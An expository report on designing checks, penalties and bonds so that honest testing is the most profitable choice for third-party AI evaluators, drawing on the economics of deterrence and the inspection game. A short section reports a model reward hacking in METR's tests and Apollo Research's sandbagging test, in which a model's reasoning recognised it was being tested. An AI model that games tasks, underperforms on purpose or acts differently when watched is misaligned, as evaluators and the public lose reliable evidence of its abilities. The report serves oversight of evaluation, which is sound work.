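# Incentive-compatible auditing: when the risk of detection makes cheating in third-party AI evaluation unprofitable

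## What third-party evaluators do and how they can cheat

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI system by an organisation outside the company that built it. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network or give real help to someone planning a biological weapon, or how easily a user can get around its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI companies, says the purpose is to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement the companies' own expertise. These benefits depend on the testers doing the work and reporting what they found. Incentive-compatible auditing uses checks, payments and penalties to make honest testing the testers' most profitable option.

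### The parties and the money

In third-party evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests a system made by an AI company (the developer). Evaluators include nonprofits such as Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio, which looks for biological risks, as well as government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on safety evaluation of the most capable systems.

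The remaining party is the overseer, anyone who checks the evaluator: a regulator, an accrediting body, a second evaluator or a challenger who disputes a finding. Overseers are still scarce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard-setters, accreditors and adjudicators around AI evaluation as being at an early stage, although some legislatures have begun to write outside evaluation into law.

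Evaluators are funded mostly by philanthropy and by payments from developers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as subsidised use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the result. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer, accepts no money from AI companies but uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use.

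An evaluator that declines a fee still depends on the developer, because the developer decides who may test an unreleased model. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recounts what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A favourable report may therefore help an evaluator get access to the next model as well as the next fee.

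### One evaluation, from contract to report

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether a model it is about to release could carry out a cyberattack. Their contract sets what the evaluator will test, what it may see, how long it has and what it may publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, the parties almost always negotiate such contracts case by case and keep the terms confidential. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier studies of audits that were called "external" although the developer chose the assessor, paid it, defined the scope and could sometimes veto a negative result.

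The rest of this report considers two ways an evaluator can cheat. In careless testing, the evaluator saves money by doing less or worse work than it claims in its evaluation report. In concealed testing, it hides, selects or alters tests or results so that the evaluation report misleads readers.

An evaluator first chooses its tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define what they want to measure, survey the available benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), inspect sample items and check that the difficulty suits the purpose. A careless evaluator uses whatever benchmark its software already includes. A concealing evaluator might choose attack tasks so hard that every current model fails them and then report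 that the model showed no dangerous skill, or it might run six benchmarks and report only the four that came out well. Preregistration makes such selection harder because the evaluator documents its experiments and has them approved before it starts work on the model.

The developer then grants access. Most evaluators can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, which Brundage and colleagues call black-box access. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Evaluators rarely see a model more than a few weeks before launch, and they often have only days to test it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

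When a developer gives an evaluator only narrow access, the evaluator does nothing wrong as long as it states this plainly. It is still responsible for describing the system it tested accurately. A careless evaluator doesn't record the model version, or doesn't compare its scores with published ones to check that the model was running properly. Concealment is different, as when an evaluator tests an early snapshot and writes as if it had tested the released product.

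Before the runs that count, the evaluator has to draw the capability out of the model, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task that it could complete with a clearer prompt, a larger token budget or a better harness (the software that gives the model its tools and memory). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would save money and make the model look safer, so the developer would have little reason to complain. This makes weak elicitation an especially tempting shortcut.

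Elicitation can also inflate a score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the test items and keep the other 20–30% untouched for the final measurement. The Network considers adjusting on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Many evaluators who do it are presumably just inexperienced, but an evaluator that knows it did this and still describes the final items as untouched is concealing it. The Network therefore also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded.

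Next the evaluator runs the tests. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so one run of each task is weak evidence. If a model attempts an attack in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attack is about 60% in ten runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60) and less than 1% in a hundred. An evaluator that stops at ten runs and calls the model thoroughly tested has been careless.

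Undisclosed retries inflate the result. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Both 20% and 89% are correct, but a reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot tell which one is reported. An evaluator can also lower the result by dropping successful attacks from the count as technical faults. Because there are often good reasons to exclude some crashed runs, a dishonest exclusion is hard to tell from routine cleaning unless the evaluator keeps the excluded runs and its reasons for excluding them.

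A second language model often grades each answer against a written rubric. Evaluators are supposed to check a sample of those grades against human judgement and to read transcripts, the full records of what the model did. Reading takes many hours, and the final score doesn't show whether it was done. OpenAI cites METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model is likely to succeed. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A careless evaluator who skipped this review would have published the 13-hour figure. A concealing evaluator could reread only the transcripts whose scores it disliked, move the pass mark after seeing the results, or overwrite the grades.

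An evaluator can mislead in the write-up without changing any numbers. "We found no evidence of this capability" is literally true even if the search was half-hearted. The evaluator can also present a result as the model's ceiling when performance was still rising with budget, or describe a worrying finding mildly near the end of the report. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, and that the prospect of a media backlash may lead them to soften critical conclusions.

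Developers usually review evaluators' reports before publication. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements that require assessors to get written approval before they publish, which the company describes as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right for embedded assessments, under which the developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Evaluators can also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. UK AISI summarises its Canadian counterpart's case for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but hold back hazardous datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. Withholding becomes misconduct when evaluators let readers believe that a partial report is complete.

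### Honest error

An evaluator can do all the work it claims, report everything and still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues list some causes: software faults that appear only after hours of testing, model updates in the middle of an evaluation, and providers that switch to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone. The test may also have missing files or a wrong answer key.

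Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, but this is harder to do in AI evaluation because both often produce the same visible result. A cyber score may be too low because the provider served a weakened model, or because the evaluator wrote only one low-effort prompt or deleted the successful runs. The published score could be identical in all three cases, and only the underlying records would differ. An overseer that punished every wrong result would therefore punish honest evaluators too.

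The journalist Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Without an agreed minimum of effort, there is reason to judge carelessness against the evaluator's own claims. An evaluator that ran ten trials and reported ten has not cheated, although its evidence is thin.

### Developers and models that cheat

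Developers and AI models can also corrupt an evaluation. A developer could train its model on the test questions, or give the evaluator a better-behaved version than the one it sells. A model may reward hack (get credit through a loophole in the task), as GPT-5.4 did in METR's tests. It may also sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Apollo Research tested for this by giving GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, but that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test in 52% of those samples, versus 0% of the comparison samples.

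A model's loophole-seeking can defeat even an honest evaluator, and the remedies are largely technical. Incentive-compatible auditing deals with the evaluator's conduct, so loophole-seeking matters here only through how the evaluator responds to it. If the evaluator says it screened for loopholes but did not, its testing was careless. If it found them and kept the inflated score, it concealed a result.

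### Why readers cannot see the effort

The public typically sees only a score and a few paragraphs about a model. The score looks the same whether the evaluator read five hundred transcripts or none. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports often omit critical details about methods, and that developers sometimes do not name their evaluators. The contract is confidential, and the logs usually stay private.

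Later events may not show whether the evaluator was thorough either. If nobody misuses the model in the following year, a careless evaluator and a thorough one will both appear to have been right. Economists call this a problem of hidden effort, in which one party relies on work it cannot observe. Most people face it when they pay a mechanic, but they choose the mechanic and want the job done well. In AI evaluation, the developer often chooses the evaluator and may be content with superficial work, while the people who most need the work done well are not party to the contract.

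### What "incentive-compatible" means

A rule or institution is incentive-compatible when even purely selfish people do best by acting honestly. For example, a city might run a tram without ticket gates, charge €3 a ride, check one ride in twenty, and fine passengers without a ticket €40. Dodging the fare then costs €2 a ride on average, so a purely selfish passenger does not buy a ticket. If the city raises the fine to €80, dodging costs €4 a ride on average, and the same selfish passenger buys one.

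Mistakes by the inspectors would weaken the deterrent. If their scanners rejected half of all valid tickets and the inspectors fined those passengers too, buying a ticket would remove only half of the risk, and dodging would again be cheaper even with an €80 fine. Similarly, for evaluators, the expected penalty for cheating minus the expected penalty for honest work mistaken for cheating must exceed the gain from cheating.

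Other work on auditing uses the idea in much the same sense. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an authority that cannot see people's private information and uses costly audits and penalties to try to get truthful reports. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes having a committee of auditors vote on whether add-ons for language models are malicious. It requires that truthful voting pay better than dishonest voting, both in a single round and over many rounds.

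Checking an AI evaluator's work is harder than checking whether a tram passenger paid, which an inspector can do by glancing at the ticket. To find out whether an evaluator read its transcripts, or tried hard enough to make a model succeed, an overseer has to examine the records or repeat part of the work, and even then may not be sure.

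## The condition that makes honest evaluation pay

An evaluator tempted to cheat faces the same choice as a tram passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket, but more money is at stake and detection is less certain. Economists have studied such choices since the 1960s, mostly among criminals and corrupt officials, and much of their work applies to evaluators with little change.

### Deriving the condition

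We assume for now that the evaluator cares only about money, does a single evaluation and knows the probabilities of being penalised. If it cheats, an overseer detects this and penalises it with probability p_d (the detection probability). If it is honest, an overseer may still penalise it by mistake, with probability p_f (the false-penalty probability). Either penalty causes the same total loss, L, which includes any fine, returned fee, forfeited deposit, lost licence and lost future business.

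An honest evaluator collects the fee, pays for the work and runs the risk of a mistake:

honest payoff = fee − honest cost − p_f × L

A cheating evaluator collects the same fee and pays less for the work. It may also earn a reward for a favourable report, and it may have to spend something on hiding what it did:

cheating payoff = fee − careless cost + reward − hiding cost − p_d × L

Honesty pays better when the first payoff is larger than the second. The fee appears in both, so it cancels. Collecting the penalties on one side and everything else on the other gives

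p_d × L − p_f × L > (honest cost − careless cost) + reward − hiding cost

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating (G), the cost saved plus the reward, less the cost of concealment. The result is the honesty condition:

(p_d − p_f) × L > G

This formula treats G as money the evaluator keeps even if an overseer catches it cheating. Anything the evaluator has to give back afterwards belongs in L. Because the fee cancels out, a higher fee encourages honesty only if a penalised evaluator has to return it or loses the chance to earn similar fees.

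The rest of this section uses an example with invented figures. A developer pays an evaluator $500,000 for testing that costs the evaluator $300,000 if done honestly and $120,000 if done carelessly. A favourable report brings the evaluator $120,000 of further business, and concealment costs nothing, so G is $180,000 + $120,000 = $300,000. Suppose that overseers penalise one cheating evaluator in four (p_d = 0.25) and one honest evaluator in fifty (p_f = 0.02). For honest work to be more profitable than cheating, L must exceed $300,000 / (0.25 − 0.02), or about $1.30 million. If L is $1 million, honest work earns $180,000 on average and cheating earns $250,000. If L is $1.5 million, honest work earns $170,000 on average and cheating earns $125,000.

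The idea of an expected penalty comes from the economist Gary Becker. In his essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published 1968), he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. An offender who gets Y from the offence and pays a fine f with probability p has an expected satisfaction of p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, this reduces to Y − p × f, so the probability and the fine matter only through their product.

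Becker concluded from this that if offenders are indifferent to risk, an authority should push the probability of catching them towards zero and raise the fine to compensate, because catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs very little. By this reasoning, an overseer could catch one cheating evaluator in a thousand and fine it a little over $300 million. Most of the later theory can be read as explaining why this would not work.

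### Penalties for honest evaluators

Becker's formula contains no term for punishing the innocent, although he listed the frequency of "nuisance arrests" among the other influences on crime. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit Harris with adding wrongful convictions to the model in 1970 and Png with modelling wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals together in 1986. In the version they use, people obey the law when the fine divided by the gain exceeds 1 / (1 − e₁ − e₂), where e₁ is the chance of convicting an innocent person and e₂ the chance of acquitting a guilty one. This is the honesty condition, with e₁ for p_f and 1 − e₂ for p_d.

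False penalties have a minus sign because they make honesty less profitable, just as the tram inspectors' faulty scanners made buying a ticket less worthwhile. Png showed that, for people indifferent to risk, one more false penalty weakens deterrence exactly as much as one more missed cheat. In the example, either raising p_f from 0.02 to 0.07 or lowering p_d from 0.25 to 0.20 shrinks the gap to 0.18 and raises the minimum loss to about $1.67 million.

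If p_d is no greater than p_f, the left-hand side of the honesty condition is zero or negative, so no fine can make it exceed a positive gain. When p_d is below p_f, a larger fine makes honesty less profitable relative to cheating, because the fine falls more often on honest evaluators. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, proves a general form of this for blockchain networks that pay independent operators to supply services such as data storage or wireless coverage. If a profitable way of cheating doesn't raise the chance of failing an audit, no combination of deposits, rewards and reputation based only on pass-or-fail results can deter it. The proof doesn't rule out schemes that use more detailed evidence.

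This could well happen in AI evaluation. An honest evaluator's logs contain crashed runs, abandoned settings and awkward exclusions, which an evaluator that fabricates its logs can leave out. An overseer who treats untidy records as a sign of misconduct might then penalise honest evaluators more often than fabricators. Qazi therefore measures detection against a cheat who manipulates the evidence as effectively as possible. The same definition works for p_d here, as long as the cost of the manipulation is subtracted from G.

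False penalties also drive honest evaluators away. According to Rizzolli and Stanca, Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, showed that legal errors generally discourage people from taking part in useful activities. An evaluator can avoid mistaken penalties entirely by declining the work. It accepts only if its profit from honest work covers the expected cost of mistakes, which is the participation condition:

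fee − honest cost ≥ p_f × L

"Honest cost" here has to include what the staff and equipment could have earned elsewhere.

The loss L must exceed G / (p_d − p_f), or evaluators will cheat, and it must be no larger than (fee − honest cost) / p_f, or honest evaluators will turn down the job. In the example, the lower limit is about $1.30 million and the upper limit is $200,000 / 0.02 = $10 million.

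As mistaken penalties become more likely, the lower limit rises and the upper limit falls. At p_f = 0.10 both are $2 million, which leaves no workable range. In general, a workable range exists only if p_d / p_f is greater than 1 + G / (fee − honest cost). With G at $300,000 and an honest profit of $200,000, overseers must be more than two and a half times as likely to penalise a cheat as an honest evaluator. A higher fee widens the range because it increases honest evaluators' profit, so they can bear a larger expected penalty without losing money. At p_f = 0.02, raising the fee to $700,000 with nothing else changed would double the upper limit to $20 million.

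Large penalties can also lead people to pay for precautions whose only use is to avoid a mistaken penalty, an effect Qazi relates to earlier work by Craswell and Calfee on uncertain legal standards. Suppose the evaluator could cut p_f from 0.02 to 0.01 by spending $50,000 on extra paperwork. At L = $1.5 million, this would save $15,000 in expected penalties, so the evaluator wouldn't do it. At L = $10 million, it would save $100,000, so the evaluator would buy the paperwork even if it didn't improve the testing. This is another reason a loss near the bottom of the workable range is safer.

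### Evaluators with little to lose

L cannot exceed what the evaluator has. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, describe the standard result that, under certain circumstances, the best fine equals a person's entire wealth, because the authority can then keep the probability of detection as low as possible. They show that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally less than the richest person's wealth and may be less than most people's.

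For an evaluator with limited means, the honesty condition sets a minimum for detection instead of a minimum for the penalty:

p_d > p_f + G / (the most the evaluator can lose)

If the evaluator in the example has only $800,000 to lose, p_d must exceed 0.02 + 0.375 = 0.395. Overseers would have to catch about two cheats in five, up from the current one in four. With $2 million to lose, p_d would only need to exceed 0.17. With $300,000 to lose, p_d would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible, so no amount of re-checking could make honesty more profitable than cheating for this evaluator.

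Limited wealth is probably the most serious practical obstacle to deterrence by penalty, since many AI evaluators are small nonprofits. Fining a government testing body moves public money from one account to another, and the people who did the careless work may not feel it. For such bodies, L consists mostly of budgets, careers and standing, which are hard to express in dollars.

Even when evaluators have enough money to pay a large penalty, overseers may be unable to collect it. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz, Lang and Summers asked why companies spend so much on monitoring employees when the simplest theory recommends little monitoring and very large penalties. They found the most plausible explanations were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. The same legal restrictions could apply to a contract that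 made an evaluator forfeit $10 million for a $500,000 job.

### Bonds and future business

An overseer can't collect a fine if the evaluator has already spent the money. A bond avoids this problem because the evaluator deposits the money in advance and forfeits it if someone establishes misconduct. Blockchain protocols call the deposit a stake and its forfeiture slashing. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers keeping law enforcers from taking bribes by requiring bonds or by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere.

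High pay works like a bond. An official who can gain b from a bribe and faces dismissal with probability p stays honest only if the job is worth at least b / p more than the next best one. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, the government recovers the cost of the extra pay by charging recruits an entrance fee. The fee is effectively a deposit that officials earn back through years of honest service. Rasmusen (1992) calls this bonding model perhaps the best-known explanation of why high wages make workers more obedient.

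An evaluator's future profits can serve the same purpose. Suppose the evaluator in the example does one such job each year, earns $200,000 from it, values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and would never work again if penalised. Allowing for the 2% yearly risk of a mistaken expulsion, the future business it would lose is worth about $1.5 million today. This exceeds the $1.30 million minimum, so the evaluator needs no bond. If the expulsion lasted only three years, the lost business would be worth less than $500,000, and a bond or fine of more than $800,000 would have to make up the difference.

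This calculation assumes that a penalised evaluator loses business, but developers who choose their own evaluators may not mind a reputation for leniency. Future business adds to L when misconduct drives clients away, and to G when a favourable report attracts them, as with the $120,000 in the example. An overseer can make the loss of business more certain by withdrawing the evaluator's licence, because developers then cannot rehire it.

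Qazi's model combines a deposit with loss of standing. In each period an operator either does its work properly or cheats, an audit returns a pass or a fail, and a fail costs the operator part of its deposit and moves it onto probation at lower pay. Honest work is the best choice in every period if and only if

slashed deposit + discounted loss from demotion ≥ Γ

Qazi calls Γ the deterrence ratio. It is the largest value of G / (p_d − p_f) over all the ways and circumstances in which cheating is profitable. L consists of the deposit and the demotion. The condition must hold at every level of standing, including the lowest, where an operator has the least reputation to lose.

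Because Γ is a maximum over ratios, the form of cheating with the largest gain isn't necessarily the hardest to deter. In the example, the full package of careless and favourable testing has a ratio of $1.30 million. Suppose the same evaluator could save $40,000 by skipping the transcripts, and that an overseer would penalise it for this with probability 0.03, against 0.02 for honest work. The ratio is then $40,000 / (0.03 − 0.02) = $4 million. A loss of $1.5 million would therefore deter the full package, but skipping the transcripts would still be profitable.

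The first of Qazi's three practical conditions concerns the cost of deposits. A deposit ties up money that could earn a return elsewhere, so an operator stays only if its pay covers that lost return, the cost of honest work, the risk of mistaken slashing and what it could earn outside. If the evaluator in the example had to put up the whole loss as a bond, and tying up the money cost 5% of the bond per job, the largest bond it would accept would fall from $10 million to $200,000 / 0.07, or about $2.9 million. The cost of the deposit does not affect the honesty condition, because honest and cheating evaluators both pay it.

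A penalised operator must also be unable to start again cheaply under a new name. Qazi requires the cost of re-entry, including a new deposit and the earnings lost while the old deposit is locked up, to be at least as large as the benefit of escaping probation. The equivalent in evaluation would be the staff of a discredited firm opening a new one the next month. Barriers that prevent this also keep out honest newcomers.

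In the model, the designer can also choose how often to audit. If audits happen only half the time and operators don't know when, both p_d and p_f fall by half, and the required loss doubles. In the example, the workable range becomes about $2.6 million to $20 million. Because mistaken penalties also become rarer, Becker's rare re-checks with huge penalties can still satisfy the participation condition. They are impractical because evaluators don't have the money to pay such penalties.

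In Qazi's account, whether a network should rely mainly on deposits or on reputation to deter cheating depends on how well audits separate honest operators from cheats. When a cryptographic proof can show with near certainty whether an operator has kept a file, Γ is small and a modest deposit is enough. When witnesses have to confirm an operator's physical location, detection is weaker and the network needs both a deposit and reputation. Qazi gives an example in which Γ is 20, operating honestly costs 10 per period and the maximum deposit is 10. The cheapest design takes the full deposit, pays operators on probation 13.5 and pays those in good standing about 10.5 more. The 13.5 covers the cost of operating honestly, what operators could earn elsewhere and the costs of the deposit. The threat of losing the extra 10.5 provides the rest of the deterrence needed beyond the deposit.

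The hardest case is a network that audits computing work, such as running AI models, by sampling its output. A substitute that takes less computation can produce output so close to the real output that p_d − p_f approaches zero and the required loss grows without limit. Qazi advises such networks to improve verification before anything else. AI evaluation looks closest to this case, since a careless report can read exactly like a careful one.

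The analogy is limited because Qazi assumes that auditors report truthfully and that software carries out every punishment automatically. The organisations that oversee AI evaluators have to decide whether to act, and they have interests of their own.

### A one-round model of checkable explanations

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives nearly the same inequality in a second model, for software agents that must justify their proposals to each other. A trading agent proposes a trade and attaches a few checkable claims, for example that the risk is within the limit. A risk manager audits the claims with some probability and accepts or rejects the trade. If the trade breaks the rules, the trader gains V when the manager accepts it and suffers a penalty when an audit exposes it. Writing the justification also lowers the trader's payoff.

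From the two payoffs in the paper, honest reporting is at least as good as misreporting when

detection probability × (V + penalty) ≥ V + cost of an honest justification − cost of a misleading one

The printed inequality has the two writing costs swapped. With them corrected, the right-hand side is G, the reward for a favourable outcome plus the cost saved by doing less. The left-hand side is p_d × L, where L includes V because an exposed trader loses the gain and also pays the penalty. No term corresponds to p_f because Bańka and Chudziak assume that audits never make mistakes. They list noisy audits and reputation as future work.

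| Honesty condition | Bańka and Chudziak | Qazi |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating (G) | Gain from an accepted bad trade, plus writing cost saved | Private gain from any form of cheating |
| Detection probability (p_d) | Chance that an audit exposes a misleading claim | Chance that a cheating operator fails the audit |
| False-penalty probability (p_f) | Zero | Chance that an honest operator fails the audit |
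| Loss (L) | Forfeited gain plus penalty | Slashed deposit plus discounted loss from demotion |
| Rounds | One | Many |

Bańka and Chudziak also ran the model with GPT-4.1 in both roles, auditing 30% of proposals and varying the gain and the penalty. Trades that broke the rules made up 0.2% of accepted trades when the gain was 1 and the penalty 2, and 0.4% when the gain was 2 and the penalty 1. Bańka and Chudziak interpret this as evidence that audits deter deception, but their own inequality doesn't support that. If writing costs are small, misreporting becomes unprofitable only when the detection probability reaches one third in the first setting and two thirds in the second, and auditing 30% of proposals can't achieve either. Something else must have kept violations rare, perhaps the manager's strict acceptance rules or a tendency of GPT-4.1 to report honestly.

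The acceptance rules had a large effect of their own. The risk manager approved at most about 9% of borderline proposals that came without checkable claims, compared with more than 96% of those with them, although all of these trades were within the rules. An overseer of evaluators could similarly refuse any report without records to check. This would make an undocumented report worthless to a cheat even without fines, but it would also hurt honest evaluators who had kept poor records.

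### Risk, belief and professional duty

The derivation assumed that the evaluator is indifferent to risk, but most small organisations are not. For a risk-averse evaluator, a 2% chance of losing $10 million is worse than a certain loss of $200,000. *Law, public enforcement of* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, treats this as a drawback of Becker's strategy, because replacing frequent small fines with rare large ones puts more risk on people who dislike it, and the harm can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

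Risk aversion lowers both ends of the workable range. Suppose the evaluator owns $12 million and values money logarithmically, so that a loss hurts more the larger the share of its wealth it takes. The minimum loss that keeps it honest falls slightly, from $1.30 million to about $1.26 million, because cheating is the riskier choice. The maximum loss it will accept falls much further, from $10 million to about $6.9 million, which makes honest evaluators harder to recruit.

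It also makes false penalties more harmful than missed cheats, whereas Png weights them equally. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this with students in Milan. Each student had €10, could take another €10 from someone else, and faced a fine of €10. When every thief and no one else was fined, so that stealing brought no net gain, 29.2% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When all the thieves and half the honest students were fined, 86.5% stole, although in these last two cases stealing left students the same €5 better off on average than staying honest.

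In a follow-up with 144 new students, the difference was wider, with 75.0% stealing when thieves might escape and 91.7% when honest students might be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca then changed the starting amounts so that the students who risked a false fine were the richer ones. The order reversed, to 94.4% and 77.8%. The larger effect of false fines came from how much the students had to lose, as risk aversion predicts, and they found no sign of a separate aversion to unjust punishment. The error rates were far higher than any overseer would want and the sums were small, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but little about its size among professional evaluators.

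A second objection is that evaluators act on the probabilities they believe, which may be wrong. The honesty condition still holds, but with believed probabilities in place of true ones. If the evaluator in the example thinks overseers catch one cheat in ten, when they actually catch one in four, the minimum loss rises from $1.30 million to $3.75 million. An evaluator that overestimates the risk of being penalized by mistake may refuse a profitable job. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, include imperfect knowledge of probabilities among the standard extensions of the theory.

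This gives overseers a reason to publish how often they re-check evaluations, how often they find misconduct, and how often an appeal overturns a penalty. People can also overestimate the risk of detection, which helps the overseer. Rizzolli and Stanca report Ehrlich's 1982 observation that outsiders may mistake a wrongful conviction for a correct one and conclude that the authorities catch more offenders than they do. Evaluators are unlikely to make this mistake, because their field is so small that they would probably soon hear if a colleague had lost a licence unfairly.

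The third objection is that many evaluators want to do honest work and wouldn't cheat for $300,000. Rizzolli and Stanca cite several studies indicating that people generally follow rules because they think it is right. Their own results suggest that this motive is real but did not hold most students back. When theft paid €5 on average, about 6% to 25% of the students refused to steal, depending on the condition. Professional evaluators, many of whom chose the field because they worry about AI, may well be more scrupulous than students in an anonymous game.

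An evaluator's sense of duty reduces the loss needed to deter cheating. If D is the amount an evaluator would give up to avoid acting dishonestly, honest work is the better choice when (p_d − p_f) × L > G − D. With D = $100,000, the minimum loss in the example falls from $1.30 million to about $870,000. For the evaluator with only $800,000 to lose, the required detection probability falls from 0.395 to 0.27. If D exceeds G and overseers penalise cheats more often than honest evaluators, no minimum penalty is needed.

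However, an overseer cannot observe D, the evaluator's sense of duty, and developers who want lenient reports have a reason to look for evaluators with little of it. Penalties therefore have to be large enough to deter less scrupulous evaluators, but penalties imposed by mistake fall on scrupulous ones too. Some penalties may also weaken the sense of duty, in which case raising L lowers D.

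## When the checkers have incentives of their own

The honesty condition takes the detection probability as given. In practice, an overseer has to decide to re-check an evaluation, pay for the work and act on the result. If re-checks cost the overseer more than they are worth to it, it will do fewer, and the detection probability will fall.

### The inspection game

Suppose every evaluator is honest. Re-checks cost money and find nothing, so the overseer stops doing them. Cheating then carries no risk, and evaluators start to cheat. When enough of them do, re-checks become worthwhile again, the overseer resumes them, and evaluators go back to honest work. Game theorists call this the inspection game. Its only solution is a mixed equilibrium, in which the overseer re-checks at random and evaluators cheat at random, each just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

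Take an evaluator that gains $300,000 by cheating, as in the earlier example, and has $800,000 to lose. Suppose overseers never penalise honest work. A re-check costs the overseer $40,000 and exposes a cheat 80% of the time, and each success is worth $200,000 to the overseer. An evaluator is indifferent between honesty and cheating when the expected penalty equals the gain:

0.8 × re-check rate × $800,000 = $300,000, so the re-check rate is about 47%

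The overseer is indifferent about re-checking when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of looking:

0.8 × cheating rate × $200,000 = $40,000, so the cheating rate is 25%

The penalty appears only in the equation for the re-check rate, so doubling it to $1.6 million cuts re-checks to about 23% and leaves cheating at 25%. A bigger penalty deters evaluators at first, but re-checks then find less cheating, and the overseer cuts back on them until cheating is as attractive as it was before. The overseer saves money, but readers are worse off because the share of all reports that are dishonest and undetected rises from about 16% to 20%.

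*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) calls this result the central paradox of law enforcement. Its model assumes that inspections never miss, so the crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the reward for a catch. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds a parameter for the efficiency of inspection, which corresponds to the 80% here. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the game to criticise what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is treating the chance of getting caught as fixed by nature when an opponent chooses it. Becker's calculation is open to this criticism whenever overseers adjust their effort to what they find.

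In this game, only changes on the overseer's side reduce cheating. If a re-check cost $20,000 instead of $40,000, the cheating rate would fall by half, to 12.5%. A method that exposed every cheat would lower cheating to 20% and the re-check rate to 37.5%.

The equilibrium is demanding because both sides must randomise at exactly the right rates. Ishikawa and Fontanari replaced the calculating players with populations of citizens and inspectors who copy peers with better results. In very large populations, crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles around the equilibrium. In small ones, chance eventually wiped out one behaviour or the other. Crime was most likely to die out when penalties were very large or barely above the gain from crime, and most likely to take over when penalties were between those extremes.

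This restores some of the effect of penalties, but the simulated citizens could only copy behaviour they saw around them, so crime could never return once it had disappeared. A real evaluator can think of cheating without an example to follow. More worryingly, when inspectors were very scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering, and crime took over if it started out rare, presumably because the few inspectors all stopped looking before it had grown. AI evaluation also has few overseers and, so far, little proven misconduct to give them a reason to keep looking.

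### Committing to re-checks in advance

An overseer can escape the cycle by binding itself to re-check at random, even when it expects to find nothing. If it commits to re-checking half of all evaluations, an evaluator who cheats gains $300,000 but loses $320,000 on average, so a selfish evaluator works honestly. The overseer spends $20,000 per evaluation and catches nobody. If each catch would prevent $200,000 of harm, an overseer without the commitment loses an average of $50,000 per evaluation, which is $30,000 more than with it.

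Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that, under very general conditions, a tax authority that can commit to an audit policy does best by auditing some returns at random and rewarding the taxpayers it finds to have been truthful. Rewards can also help deter cheating by evaluators who have little to lose. If an evaluator received $200,000 for passing a re-check, failing one would cost it $1 million, including the lost reward, and the re-check rate needed for honesty would fall from 47% to 37.5%. The reward would cost the overseer about $75,000 per evaluation on average.

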